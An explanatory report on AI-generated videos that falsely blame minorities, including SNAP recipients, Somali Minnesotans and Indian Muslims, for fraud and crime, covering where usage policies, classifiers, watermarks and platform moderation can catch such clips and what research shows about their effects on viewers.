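# AI-Generated Media That Blames Minorities for Fraud and Crime, and Whether AI Usage Policies and Filters Catch It

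## What is scapegoating media, and where could it be stopped?

Scapegoating media is synthetic media (images, audio or video that an AI model has made or substantially altered) that presents an ethnic or religious group as responsible for fraud, crime or some other wrong, often through invented members of the group. A typical clip was posted on TikTok on 28 October 2025. In the 15-second video, a woman on an Atlanta sidewalk tells a television reporter that she gets over $2,500 a month in food stamps, US government food aid for people on low incomes, and sells $2,000 worth of them for cash. In the Lead Stories fact-check *Video of Atlanta Lady Saying She Sells Her $2,000 In SNAP*, Duke (2025) traced the clip to a channel that labels its videos as AI-generated, and found copies elsewhere without the label.

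The woman uses no slur and threatens nobody, and Duke found no real footage of her. Near the end she says, "Folks say we're taking advantage, but that's how we get by." Because she says "we," an invented person's confession becomes a claim about many real people.

### A working definition

A clip counts as scapegoating media if it meets four conditions:

1. It signals a protected group, meaning people who share a trait such as race, ethnicity, religion or national origin that hate-speech rules shield from attack.
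2. It attributes a wrong to the group or to someone in it.
3. The event it depicts never happened.
4. It implicates the group beyond the individual on screen.

Conditions 1 and 3 are usually easy to settle. The signal can be a face, a headscarf, an accent or a surname, and the event either happened or it didn't. Condition 2 is harder to judge when nobody in the clip makes an accusation. One fake video described in Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business* shows distraught Walmart employees of colour getting into a van belonging to ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The clip arguably still attributes a wrong to them by showing them being punished for it.

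Condition 4 is the hardest to apply. A prejudiced viewer can take any minority offender as typical, so if the viewer's inference were enough, every crime drama with a minority villain would qualify. The generalisation has to come from the clip or something posted with it. In the Atlanta clip it comes from the word "we", which could mean the woman's ethnic group, people on food stamps, or just her household. A caption can generalise more bluntly. So can putting two things side by side, as in the clip covered by Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Claims American Couple Who Moved to London to Escape Trump* (2026), where a couple can't get home during Muslim prayer and also get robbed. A series can also generalise even if no single clip in it does. Axios reported several fake videos of Black women talking about abusing their food aid, and a feed with enough of those amounts to a claim about Black women.

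People will draw the line for condition 4 in different places, which matters a lot if the definition is to become a rule.

### Why the existing categories fit badly

The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a working definition of hate speech as any communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person or group because of who they are. The definition includes images and memes, and it covers identities that are only perceived, so it doesn't matter much that the woman is invented. But it is not a legal definition, and international human rights law has no universal one. That law requires states to prohibit a narrower range of speech. The United Nations cites Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which concerns advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility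 or violence.

The Atlanta clip is nowhere near incitement on its face, and the woman in it insults nobody. Two moderators applying the same definition could still disagree about it. One who looks for pejorative language won't find any, but one who asks whether the clip demeans a group could easily say yes.

Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. The clip is false and plausibly damaging, but the person in it is invented, so they have no reputation to lose and can't sue. The real people it harms belong to a group so large that none of them can easily show the statement was about her. "Group defamation", a false factual accusation that damages the standing of a group rather than of one identifiable person, is a much better name for the harm, though a court might not act on it.

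The UN takes its definitions of disinformation and misinformation from UNESCO, its education and culture agency. Disinformation is false information deliberately created to harm a person, social group, organisation or country, while misinformation is false information without the intent to harm. A file alone doesn't reveal that intent. The maker of the Atlanta clip may have wanted to smear people on food stamps, or may have just wanted views. Somebody who strips off the AI label and reposts the clip is more likely to be spreading disinformation, while somebody who believes the copy and passes it on is spreading misinformation. In an odder case, Axios found a user who identified a video as fake but still encouraged others to share it because it justified the user's views about food-stamp fraud.

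The concept of scapegoating comes from social psychology rather than from law or content moderation. *Shifting Punishment onto Minorities* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2023) describes it as aggrieved people taking revenge on an innocent person, typically when they can't punish whoever caused the harm. The researchers tested this on 337 students from the Slovak majority. Each student considered cases in which one stranger destroyed some, all or none of the 8 euros that a second stranger had earned. The student could then pay 10 cents per euro to take money from a bystander, a third stranger who had played no part in it. About 23% of the students shifted punishment onto the bystander. When earnings had been destroyed, that punishment was more than twice as high if the bystander was Roma rather than Slovak, but the researchers found no discrimination when nothing had been destroyed.

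The experiment isolates a purer form of scapegoating than fake videos involve, because the students knew that the bystander was innocent. Bauer and colleagues designed it that way because people in a majority often wrongly hold the minority responsible in real life, and they wanted to exclude that complication. A fake confession encourages that mistake by making the minority look guilty. The term "scapegoating media" therefore uses "scapegoating" in its looser, everyday sense of blaming the wrong people.

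These ideas often overlap in practice. The United Nations describes extremist groups and populist figures who used disinformation and conspiracy theories to scapegoat Jews, Muslims, people of Asian descent and others for the spread of COVID-19. But companies tend to write and enforce their rules one category at a time, so reviewers can let a clip through with decisions that are each defensible on their own. A reviewer checking for hate can pass the Atlanta clip because it has no slur. One checking for deception can pass the original because it has a label, and one checking for defamation can pass it because it shows no real victim.

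### Five example clips

The five clips below are imaginary because real clips differ in many ways at once, which makes them hard to use for comparing rules. The differences between these five are easy to name.

| Clip | Content | Change from A |
|---|---|---|
| A | An invented woman from a visible minority tells a reporter that she sells her welfare benefits. There is no slur and no AI label. | |
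| B | The same video with the caption "they all do it". | An explicit claim about the group |
| C | The same script, with an invented speaker from the majority population. | The group on screen |
| D | A labelled and accurate reconstruction of a real fraud conviction. The offender comes from the same minority as the woman in A. | A true event, and a label |
| E | Clip A with a slur and a dehumanising comparison. | Overt hate |

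A follows the Atlanta clip closely, including the ambiguous "we", but its reporter holds a blank microphone. The microphone in the Atlanta clip has the name of a real station, Fox 5, and a company could remove the video for that alone, as impersonation of a news outlet. With A, the only possible ground for objection is the accusation.

B clearly meets condition 4. C is a control, identical to A except for the group. The majority has a race too, and rules against racial hatred usually protect it, so C arguably meets condition 1. It fails condition 4 because few viewers would take a majority speaker's "we" to mean everybody of her race. D fails condition 3. People could still use it to do harm, and UNESCO calls reality-based material used that way "mal-information", but a rule against false accusations should not be used to remove a true one. E is the easy case, and a filter that misses it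 is unlikely to work well on A.

### From prompt to platform

A usage policy is an AI company's rules for what customers may do with its models. A classifier is a model that sorts a prompt, image or video into allowed or disallowed categories. Companies use classifiers, along with human reviewers and account penalties, to enforce their policies. A company can forbid content that none of its classifiers check for, and a classifier can block content that the company allows. For example, OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which covers the company's video generator, includes a rule against content that defames others. Its test results cover sexual content, self-harm, violence, political persuasion, and extremism and hate, but not defamation. When Axios asked Google about racist fakes, Google pointed to its use policy, which sets out what the company forbids but doesn't show whether any of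 its filters would recognise clip A.

Sora is also a good example for showing where somebody could stop a clip. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, names it as the source of a food-stamp interview that appears to be the Atlanta one. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app closed on 26 April 2026, and the company set 24 September as the end date for outside developers' access. But newer systems have the same basic layout, including the image generator in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026).

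In the prompt check, an early stage, classifiers examine the user's request, and if they flag it, the system makes no video. Google's video model Veo has a similar stage, and Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* lists the categories behind its error codes, including hate, violence, toxic content, celebrities and third-party content. The list doesn't include false accusation, though it has a catch-all category for miscellaneous safety issues. A prompt check would find very little evidence of scapegoating in a request for Clip A. A satirist, a fraud-prevention trainer and a racist could all ask for a street interview with a woman who sells her food stamps, and her ethnicity might be a single adjective in the request.

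A model can also refuse a request. With ChatGPT Images 2.5, a language model checks the request against policy before it reaches the image generator, so this refusal comes before the main input check. Unlike a list of banned words, a language model can consider the apparent purpose of a request, but it has only the user's account to rely on.

The check on the finished output has more information to use. For Sora, OpenAI ran video frames, audio transcripts and scene descriptions through its safety models, including a reasoning model trained on its content policies. This is the first stage at which the woman's face and her words are both available, so it is probably the AI company's best chance of catching A. It doesn't help with B if the user adds the caption later, while posting to TikTok, because A and B are then the same file when they leave the generator.

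Output checks also don't handle edited real footage very well, since a real person with altered speech may look ordinary. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) notes that this video model can change what people say in an existing video. Google restricted that capability at release and said it was still working out how to offer it safely.

Watermarks and labels come next. Unlike the earlier checks, they let the clip through and identify it as AI-generated. OpenAI put a visible moving watermark on downloaded Sora videos, along with metadata in C2PA, an industry format that records where a file came from. Google's SynthID hides a signal in the picture itself. OpenAI said these tools had to make up for a weakness in its filters, because some deceptive content is "highly contextual and not easily detectable by classifiers".

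Labels are an unreliable safeguard. Several companies offer to remove watermarks, The Star notes, and ordinary editing or sharing can wipe the metadata. Even when these signals survive, platforms often ignore them. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of theirs, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 out of 105. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, dates the audit to March 2026 and says one reason for the gaps is that Meta's AI tool marks its images with a metadata field that Instagram recognises but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube don't check. YouTube may do better now. The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* reported that automatic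 detection would begin rolling out there in May 2026, though a label doesn't reduce a video's recommendations or advertising revenue.

Viewers can also miss a label or disregard it. The original food-stamp clip had an AI tag on TikTok. The New York Times used AI tools to help classify more than 3,000 users' comments on the clip there, and found that nearly two-thirds of the commenters responded as if it were real. Commenters aren't a representative sample of viewers, however.

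Account enforcement happens after a video has been made. OpenAI took reports from users inside the Sora app, combined automation with human review to find patterns of misuse, and could remove content or penalise the account. This stage is valuable against scapegoating media because it can find patterns across an account's videos. One clip of a member of a minority cheating on welfare could be a clumsy joke, but forty from the same account, all showing the same minority, are hard to explain that way. A filter that checks one video at a time cannot distinguish these cases.

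The last place a clip can be stopped is the platform where someone posts it, which usually belongs to a different company with its own rules. Most big platforms require users to disclose AI content and broadly prohibit content intended to deceive, according to The Star. Platform moderators can see the caption, the comments and the posting history, so they can tell B from A. They can't see the prompt, and by the time they act, thousands or millions of people may have watched the clip. Platforms are also sometimes the only check. OpenAI told the Times that Sora was one of dozens of similar tools, many of which have no safeguards at all, and clips from tools without safeguards reach the platform without passing through any of the earlier stages.

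## What has been made, and how did it spread?

### Food stamps and the 2025 shutdown

The Atlanta clip was one of many. In October 2025, a US government shutdown threatened food-stamp payments from 1 November. About 42 million Americans get these payments through the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). *Fake AI-Generated Videos Perpetuate Stereotypes About SNAP Recipients*, a bulletin from the US health-policy research group KFF, describes fake videos of recipients that circulated throughout the shutdown. Several got millions of views within days.

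The scenes are repetitive. HuffPost's *This Racist SNAP Video Is Everywhere Online* describes scenes of women, mostly Black, arguing with shop staff over a declined benefit card, stealing groceries, or boasting that they are "set" because of the aid they get for children by several fathers. Wilkins's *Fox News Falls for AI-Generated Footage of Poor People* describes a woman raging at a store employee because "they cut my food stamps." Tom Mould, an anthropologist who has interviewed SNAP recipients, told HuffPost that grocery stores are a common setting because they are where Americans see strangers pay with benefit cards and judge what they buy.

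AfroTech, citing Futurism, reports that the Atlanta clip drew over 1.7 million views in total, including nearly 500,000 on a TikTok post that later disappeared. AfroTech says the clip was made with Sora 2. Mila Joy, a right-wing influencer with more than 427,000 followers on X, treated the confession as real and called it "an absolute SCAM."

Fox News Digital also mistook other clips from the same wave for real footage. On the afternoon of 31 October, it ran a story under a headline claiming that SNAP beneficiaries were threatening to "ransack" stores. TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries’ Complaints* recovered the original wording from a web archive. The writer had quoted several TikTok videos as the words of real people, including a woman who asked how she was supposed to feed her seven children. The story also mentioned that Brett Cooper, a Fox News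 contributor, had called the video "insane" on her YouTube channel. Once Fox realised its mistake, it turned the piece into a story about AI videos going viral, cut the part about Cooper, and added an editor's note acknowledging only that the article had covered some apparently AI-generated videos "without noting that."

Techdirt objected that this badly understated the error, because Fox had no story unless real women had made the threats. That seems largely right, but HuffPost found that one TikTok linked in the Fox article did show a real woman. Somebody had edited the video to show her saying that taxpayers were responsible for her child, without the context that she was joking. An edit like that doesn't require AI, so a rule about synthetic media wouldn't cover it.

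How far from reality were the clips? HuffPost cites a 2018 report by the Congressional Research Service, which found that for every 10,000 households on SNAP, investigators had established fraud by a recipient in about 14. That counts only the fraud they caught, so the real rate is higher by some unknown amount, but it is a long way from "everybody does it". The casting is off too. In 2020, 44.6% of adult recipients were white and 27% were Black. (HuffPost calls the white share a majority, which it isn't, though it is the largest share.)

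The "welfare queen" stereotype came from treating one real case as typical. Linda Taylor, a Chicago woman of ambiguous race, defrauded the government in the 1970s, and Ronald Reagan's campaign speeches made her crimes famous. AI lets people invent such examples instead of finding a real one.

Not everyone who spread the clips was fooled. A prominent label might have alerted the Fox writer, but it would not have stopped the user Axios found sharing a clip despite knowing it was fake.

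### Real fraud and invented defendants in Minnesota

The Minnesota case is harder to judge because much of the fraud was real. Feeding Our Future was a nonprofit that received federal money to feed children from low-income families. The FBI began investigating it in May 2021, and in September 2022 prosecutors charged 47 people, who they said had stolen $250 million and spent it on holidays, real estate, jewellery and luxury cars. Sherman (2026) reports in *Trump officials tout Minnesota fraud charges. Most started before he took office* that prosecutors had charged 98 people by the end of 2025: 78 over the meals, five over a related plot to bribe a juror, 13 over housing aid and two over autism services.

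Of the 98 defendants in these cases, 64 have been convicted and 85 are of Somali descent, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Establishes New Department of Justice Division* (2026). Axios' *What to know about fraud allegations behind Trump's attacks on Somalis* (2025) notes that the ringleader, Aimee Bock, is white, and that most of the Somali defendants are US citizens. A court sentenced Bock to more than 41 years in prison in May 2026, and she has appealed, according to KFGO's *Daycare owner pleads guilty to two fraud charges* (2026). The same article reports that the owner of Future Leaders Early Learning, a daycare in Minneapolis, pleaded guilty and admitted receiving over $850,000 through the meals scheme. It is therefore true that some daycare operators in Minnesota committed fraud.

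Official figures show that 85 of the 98 people charged, or 87%, are of Somali descent, but they are a small share of Somalis. Associated Press' *Trump’s attacks on Minnesota’s Somali community cast a spotlight on fraud cases* puts the local Somali population at about 84,000, so prosecutors have charged about one in every thousand. Even if they have found only a tenth of the offenders, the figure would be about one in a hundred. The 87% figure is accurate, but it's very easy to hear it and draw a conclusion about Somalis in general.

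The first number may be so high because networks tend to recruit among people who already know each other, and Joseph Thompson, then the acting US attorney, described each case as part of one network. You can't infer much about the defendants' neighbours from a few dozen connected people. Representative Ilhan Omar made a similar point in Associated Press' *Ilhan Omar urges Americans not to blame the Somali community* (2025). President Trump, by contrast, called Minnesota's Somalis "garbage."

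In late December 2025, Nick Shirley, a conservative YouTuber, posted a video in which he visited Somali-run daycare centres and alleged that they were taking public money without looking after any children. The Star Tribune reported that he put the fraud at $111 million. His video was not AI-generated, but it set off a wave of AI clips. On 30 December, the Trump administration froze federal child care funds to Minnesota, partly in response to Shirley's claims.

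State investigators then checked nine of the centres and found them "operating as expected", with children at eight, according to CBS News' *9 Minnesota child care centers discussed in viral video "operating as expected"*. The ninth had not yet opened for the day. In FOX 9's *Minnesota officials respond to day care fraud viral video*, the head of the state agency said inspectors had made unannounced visits to all the featured centres in the previous six months and had seen about as many children as they expected. She wondered whether Shirley had filmed outside opening hours.

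This is good evidence against the claim that the centres were empty shells. It's weaker evidence about billing, because a centre full of children can still bill for more than it has. WCBM's *Minnesota agency gives update on childcare centers seen in viral video* reports that the state also had open investigations at four of the nine centres, and 55 across the whole child care programme. But an "investigation" can be as little as a single compliance check, so an open one doesn't establish guilt. As of January 2026, the state had found no fraud at these centres but hadn't finished looking.

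The White House's *Here's What the Trump Administration Is Doing to Crush Minnesota's Fraud Epidemic* (2026) credits Shirley's "shocking video" and refers to "Somali-dominated scams." In October 2026 Trump handed Shirley a $10,000 check in the Oval Office as the White House launched a $25 million programme for fraud tips, according to CBS News' *Trump presents $10,000 check to Nick Shirley* (2026).

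The AI clips began to appear within two weeks of Shirley's video. One shows US Marshals confiscating a Lamborghini from a Somali daycare owner. Thompson (2026), in *Video Of U.S. Marshals Confiscating A Lamborghini From A Somali Daycare Owner*, found that the clip carried a moving Sora watermark and the handle of the user who had prompted it. A TikTok user reposted it on 9 January, and four days later an X account posted it with the caption "How funny is this?"

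The YouTube channel Judged4life posted a more successful clip on 21 January. In it, a judge sentences a Somali man to 30 years for using daycares as cover for a massive fraud. The man asks, "Can you just deport me?" The judge refuses and says he will be deported after serving the full sentence. The clip had 2.5 million views when Duke (2026) checked it for *Video Of Somali Defendant Sentenced To 30 Years For Child Care Fraud*. The fake was not especially good, as the defence lawyer never moves, even when her client begs. Neither the video nor the channel carried an AI disclaimer, so Duke had to rely on a detection tool, which gave a 99.4% likelihood that the clip was AI-generated.

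Four of the same channel's videos reappeared in March in a 59-second montage on X. *FAKE AI Montage Does NOT Show Real Convictions Or Repossessions* (Thompson, 2026) describes two Somali women objecting to a judge's rulings, another arguing while a tow truck takes away a green Lamborghini, and a traveller stopped at an airport with a suitcase full of cash. This time the poster labelled the video, using X's recently introduced "Made with AI" tag. The caption named Feeding Our Future, gave prosecutors' own figure of about $250 million, and asked why "these foreign nationals" hadn't been deported. It attached real facts about real defendants to pictures of people who don't exist. Its political point depended on the defendants being foreign nationals, which is false for most of the Somali defendants, who are citizens.

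The montage combines the true facts of clip D with the invented people of clip A. A moderator who checked the caption would find much of it accurate.

The White House also posted its own AI video, in the style of a Pixar film. SAN's *Trump admin. eyeing denaturalization for Somalis in Minnesota fraud* says it shows a group of Somali men travelling to Minnesota to defraud the state's daycare programmes, and The Independent's *Trump administration shares AI-generated fake trailer denigrating Somali immigrants* describes it as a trailer for a film that doesn't exist. Nobody would mistake a cartoon for courtroom footage, so rules against deception barely apply to it. But it accuses a group much more plainly than the Atlanta clip does, because it presents fraud as the men's reason for migrating.

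### India

The largest systematic collection comes from India. *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2025) documents 1,326 AI-generated posts attacking Muslims. Researchers found them by reviewing by hand what 297 public accounts on X, Instagram and Facebook had posted from May 2023 to May 2025. They chose accounts that posted in Hindi or English and had large followings, high engagement and a consistent record of hateful posts.

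The researchers sorted most of these into four themes: conspiracy theories about Muslims, exclusionary and dehumanising rhetoric, sexualised images of Muslim women, and images that make violence against Muslims look attractive. Posting was rare until mid-2024 and then rose sharply. One peak, in September 2024, coincided with "Rail Jihad", a conspiracy theory that Muslims were sabotaging the railways. Another came in March 2025, when hateful accounts took up the trend for AI pictures in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli.

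The conspiracy theme is the closest to scapegoating media, since it accuses a whole community of invented crimes. Much of the rest is overt hate, such as images of Muslims as snakes in skullcaps, which belong with clip E. The researchers included a post only if it contained an explicit hateful reference to Muslim identity, so they might have excluded an Indian version of clip A, with its friendly confession and no insult.

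The reported engagement total of 27.3 million includes 24.5 million views, nearly all of them on X. Likes, comments and shares come to about 2.8 million. Instagram accounts for about 1.8 million of these, against roughly 770,000 on X, despite having fewer posts. X leads by more than ten to one when views are included. The sexualised images had the highest engagement of any theme, at 6.7 million, which must also be mostly views. Platforms had removed one of the 187 posts reported to them.

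Political parties also make this material and post it under their own names. On 15 September 2025, a week before a local election, the Assam branch of India's governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) posted a 36-second AI video called "Assam without BJP". Scroll's *Congress accuses Assam BJP of ‘spreading venom’ through AI-generated video* describes visibly Muslim people filling the state's public places. According to the court application in Scroll's *SC issues notice on plea seeking removal of AI-generated video*, the video also shows visibly Muslim illegal migrants entering Assam, Muslims acquiring government land, and a state that has become 90% Muslim. The rival Congress party complained to the police and appealed to the Election Commission, and the Supreme Court issued a notice on the application to have the video removed.

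The video accuses Muslims of crimes, illegal entry and land-grabbing, without using a slur. In February 2026 the same party branch posted a more explicit 18-second clip captioned "Point blank shot". Alt News found that it alternates between apparently real footage of Assam's chief minister with an air rifle and AI images of men in skullcaps and beards under fire. On-screen slogans included "No mercy". Scroll reports that the party deleted the clip after criticism on social media. Opponents of the earlier video, which showed Muslims as invaders rather than targets, had to go to court. The contrast is suggestive, but it's only one pair of videos.

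### Europe and Australia

European parties have used similar pictures. According to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, Italian opposition parties filed a complaint in April 2025 against the League, Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini's party, over AI images of men of colour assaulting women or police. The League had linked the images to reports of immigrant crime, connections the Center calls spurious. The Center also cites a European Digital Media Observatory investigation, which found parties and influencers in Germany, Poland, France, Italy and Ireland contrasting idyllic white communities with menacing dark-skinned migrants. AI images also helped stir up anti-Muslim hostility in the UK after the 2024 Southport stabbings.

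More recent clips often portray minorities as above the law. Full Fact's *Videos of woman in niqab telling police ‘you can’t arrest me’* (August 2026), a British fact-check, covers several AI clips of police arresting an invented woman in a supermarket, who tells them they can't arrest her because she's Muslim. Several Facebook accounts shared the clips.

The London video about the American couple, from December 2026, works the same way. In it, the wife posts a picture of the man who robbed them, and a police officer arrests her for it. "We don't investigate minorities, madam," he says. Seven months after the Sora app closed, Lead Stories ran the file through Google's SynthID detector, which identified OpenAI's tools. The satirical account that posted the video on X had applied the "Made with AI" label.

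The London clip accuses the thief, the police, and the sort of liberal who waits 40 minutes behind street prayers to reach her own front door and says "It's their culture." Its joke only works if the viewer accepts that minorities in London commit crimes and get away with them, though the clip could be defended as a satire on British policing. The supermarket clips depend on the same assumption about minorities, without the satirical frame.

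An Australian example from October 2026 is milder. Lee's fact-check for the news agency AAP, *Muslim worshippers on Aussie street are AI creations*, traced a viral video of Muslim men blocking a street with their prayers to a Facebook page called Aussie Bulletin. The video contained an invisible SynthID watermark, and many Facebook users appeared to believe it was real. Obstructing a road is a fairly minor wrong, so the video barely meets condition 2.

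Euronews' *Wave of AI videos showing far-right protests in Europe spreads online* (2026) describes AI-generated clips that spread widely on TikTok, showing protests across Europe that never happened. The clips show angry crowds but don't accuse a minority of anything. Experts told Euronews that they were an attempt to "amplify societal polarisation."

### Makers and motives

| Case | Tool | Maker or early poster | AI label | Known views | Response |
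|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta food-stamp interview | Sora 2 | TikTok channel what.if1411 | On the original, not on some copies | Over 1.7 million | Duke debunked it; a TikTok post with nearly 500,000 views disappeared |
| Seized Lamborghini | Sora | A Sora user, @rebuiltauto | Visible watermark | – | Thompson debunked it |
| Somali defendant | Unidentified | YouTube channel Judged4life | None | 2.5 million | Duke debunked it |
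| Minnesota montage | Unidentified | An X user, with Judged4life's clips | "Made with AI" | – | Thompson debunked it |
| Film trailer about Somalis | Unidentified | The White House | – | – | Press criticism, including from The Independent |
| "Assam without BJP" | Unidentified | BJP Assam | – | – | Police complaint and a Supreme Court notice, as Scroll reported |
| Woman in a supermarket | Unidentified | Several Facebook accounts | – | – | Full Fact debunked it |
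| Prayers in an Australian street | Unidentified | Facebook page Aussie Bulletin | Invisible watermark | – | Lee debunked it |
| American couple in London | An OpenAI tool | Satirical X account @DrClownPhD | "Made with AI" | – | Lead Stories debunked it |

Money is the motive people mention most. TikTok and other platforms pay users for the interactions their posts get. Rianna Walcott, a researcher at the Black Communication and Technology Lab, told Axios that a clip made for "outrage farming" doesn't have to be accurate or even interesting as long as people watch it. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI videos, calls the food-stamp clips "rage bait" because angry comments help a video spread as well as approving ones. He told HuffPost that he had written to one TikTok account behind the clips to say it would never earn enough to justify the damage. The owner didn't answer, but deleted the video.

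But the evidence for this motive is mostly circumstantial. Judged4life looks like a business because it posts one fake after another and took up Somali daycare fraud just when the news was covering it heavily. Somebody chasing views would do that, but so would somebody who dislikes Somalis and enjoys making videos. Neither Duke nor Thompson identified the owner or showed what the channel earned.

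The motives of the parties and the White House are much easier to infer, because they posted under their own names and, in Assam, an election was days away. The petitioners against the Assam video argued that its whole purpose was to win votes by promising to save the state from a Muslim takeover. Political actors also don't always need viewers to believe the scenes are real. For example, the Assam video is set in the future, and the White House trailer is a cartoon.

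Mockery is the third motive and the hardest to separate from the others. The London clip comes from an account that invites people to "laugh at the world's current absurdities", and the X user who posted the Lamborghini clip found it funny. The White House trailer is also mockery, but it comes from a government with the power to act on the accusation. Around the same time, the White House press secretary said the administration was "not afraid" to strip Somali Americans of their citizenship.

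The motives behind a clip also change as people share it. Judged4life's videos may well have started out as a way to earn money from courtroom drama. Someone on X then cut four of them together, added facts about a real fraud, and used them to argue for deportation. This didn't require the maker to share that aim or the poster to make any footage. A rule based on intent would have to treat the same footage differently in January and in March.

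### What the known cases can't show

We can't tell from these cases how common scapegoating media is. Fact-checkers tend to pick up clips that have already spread, and they can only debunk those they can show are fake. Sora's visible watermark made the Lamborghini clip easy to identify. A better fake from a tool that leaves no mark, seen by 3,000 people in a private group, would probably never appear in a table like the one above. So the table partly reflects which tools are easiest to recognise.

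Incident databases have the same problem because they draw on the press. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Fox News Spreads Misinformation After Airing Racist AI-Generated SNAP Videos* has a machine-written summary of news coverage. That one entry covers a whole wave of videos, which another editor could reasonably have logged as twenty incidents. According to the title, Fox aired the videos, but the story that TheWrap documented was a web article. Readers can use a database like this to learn that something happened, but counting its entries mostly measures what journalists wrote about.

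The Indian study has a proper method, which is a big improvement, but the researchers selected its 297 accounts for their hatefulness. Those accounts averaged about 4.5 posts each over two years, which can't tell us what share of Indian social media attacks Muslims with AI. The rise after mid-2024 could mean that hateful accounts became more hateful, or that they started using AI images when everybody else did.

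Reported cases are probably least reliable for comparing how often different groups are targeted. HuffPost and KFF both found that the food-stamp clips showed mostly Black women, and since about a quarter of adult recipients are Black, it's hard to believe the casting was neutral. But nobody drew a random sample, and a fake video of a white man selling his food stamps is much less likely to prompt an article about racism, so such clips could be more common than the coverage suggests.

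View counts include repeat views and people who scrolled past after a second, and they usually leave out copies on other platforms. To estimate prevalence, researchers would need a random sample of everything posted on a platform, preferably weighted by views, and people to code each video for the group shown and the alleged wrongdoing. The platforms are best placed to draw that sample because they hold the data.

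## Does it change what people believe or do?

Even an exact count of views wouldn't show that the clips do harm, because people can watch a video without changing what they believe or do. "Harm" could also mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Viewers think worse of the group. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to watch clip A, clip C or nothing, then measure their opinion of the group, ideally again some weeks later.
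2. Support for policies that help the group falls. The same experiment would work with questions about policy, though a donation or a signed petition would be more convincing than a ticked box.
3. People harass or attack members of the group. Nobody could ethically run that experiment, so the evidence would have to come from records of incidents, compared across places or weeks with more and less exposure.
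4. Members lose confidence that others accept them as equals, a harm that the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has stressed. Researchers would have to ask the members themselves.

One of these harms can occur without another. For example, a clip that persuades nobody could still frighten a Somali woman in Minneapolis who notices that it has 2.5 million views.

### Opinions of the group

A single video can make people blame a whole group more. Bruneau, Kteily and Falk (2018), in *Interventions Highlighting Hypocrisy Reduce Collective Blame of Muslims*, looked for videos that would stop Americans from holding all Muslims responsible for terrorism. They randomly split 1,765 non-Muslim Americans into ten groups. Eight groups each watched a different video meant to reduce blame, one watched nothing, and one watched a three-minute interview in which a Syrian-born woman attacks Islam as backward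 and violent. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible "Muslims in general" were for the recent attack at Brussels Airport.

People who watched nothing gave an average rating of about 30, and those who saw the hostile interview gave about 40. The difference is 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers typically vary), which researchers usually call small. Prejudice rose by 0.29 standard deviations and dehumanisation by 0.27. To measure dehumanisation, researchers asked people to place Muslims and Americans on the drawing of an ape evolving into a man.

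The woman in the interview was real and argued openly about Muslims as a group, so the video resembles clip B much more than clip A. Of the eight videos meant to reduce blame, only one clearly did, cutting the average to about 21 by pointing out that people don't blame all Christians for Christian extremists. Only one hostile video was tested, so it would be risky to assume that every other one works as well.

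Effects on stereotypes can also be inconsistent and short-lived. *Experimental Effects of Achievement Gap News Reporting on Viewers' Racial Stereotypes* covers two studies of a news video about the gap in school results between Black and white American students. The video increased viewers' exaggeration of the stereotype by 0.38 standard deviations, but the effect faded within two weeks. Their unconscious stereotyping of Black students as less competent rose by 0.22 in the first study and by a statistically insignificant 0.12 in the second. The video had no effect on the stereotypes viewers openly endorsed.

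The experiment closest in subject to the food-stamp clips dates from the late 1990s. Franklin Gilliam, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes it in Nieman Reports' *The ‘Welfare Queen’ Experiment*. He showed people at a Los Angeles shopping mall an 11-minute newscast containing a story about "Rhonda Germaine," an invented mother who worried that new welfare laws would make it harder to care for her children. Some viewers saw a photo of Rhonda as a Black woman, some saw her as a white woman, and some got the story without a photo. A control group didn't see the story. The photo appeared twice, for about five seconds each time.

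Gilliam expected the Black Rhonda to do the most damage, and on some measures she did. White viewers who saw her opposed welfare spending 5% more than those who saw the white Rhonda, and blamed welfare dependency on individual failings 10% more. But negative views of Black people were strongest among viewers of the *white* Rhonda, 12% higher than among viewers of the Black Rhonda and 23% higher than among people who saw no photo.

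One possible explanation for this strange result is that white viewers already associated welfare with Black people, so even a white recipient brought the stereotype to mind. The economics paper *Race and Redistribution* supports the first part, since its participants greatly overestimated the share of welfare recipients who are Black. But this explanation doesn't account for why the story without a photo did less damage than either version with one. The result could also be noise, because Gilliam reports no margins of error and the only sample size he mentions is 136, for part of the study.

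If this result isn't noise, a video of a white woman selling her benefits might also make viewers think worse of a minority. An experiment that compared only clips A and C could then find no difference even if both were harmful, so it would need a group that watched neither.

Rhonda was also a much more sympathetic figure than the woman in clip A. She committed no fraud and was worried about her children.

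### Support for policies

The evidence for an effect on policy views is weaker. The hostile interview in the study by Bruneau and colleagues didn't significantly change support for anti-Muslim policies, such as a ban on new mosques, or how people divided a counterterrorism budget between policing Muslim communities and building them schools and libraries.

The interview may still have affected support for the anti-Muslim policies. Going by the published averages, support was about 0.1 standard deviations higher among people who saw it, with a margin of error of about 0.2 in either direction. So the true effect could be zero or about as large as the effect on blame.

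In a separate survey of 193 people, those who blamed Muslims collectively were much more likely to support the policies (a correlation of 0.68). But people who already dislike Muslims would probably do both with or without a video, so the correlation doesn't show that a video which raises blame will eventually raise support for the policies too.

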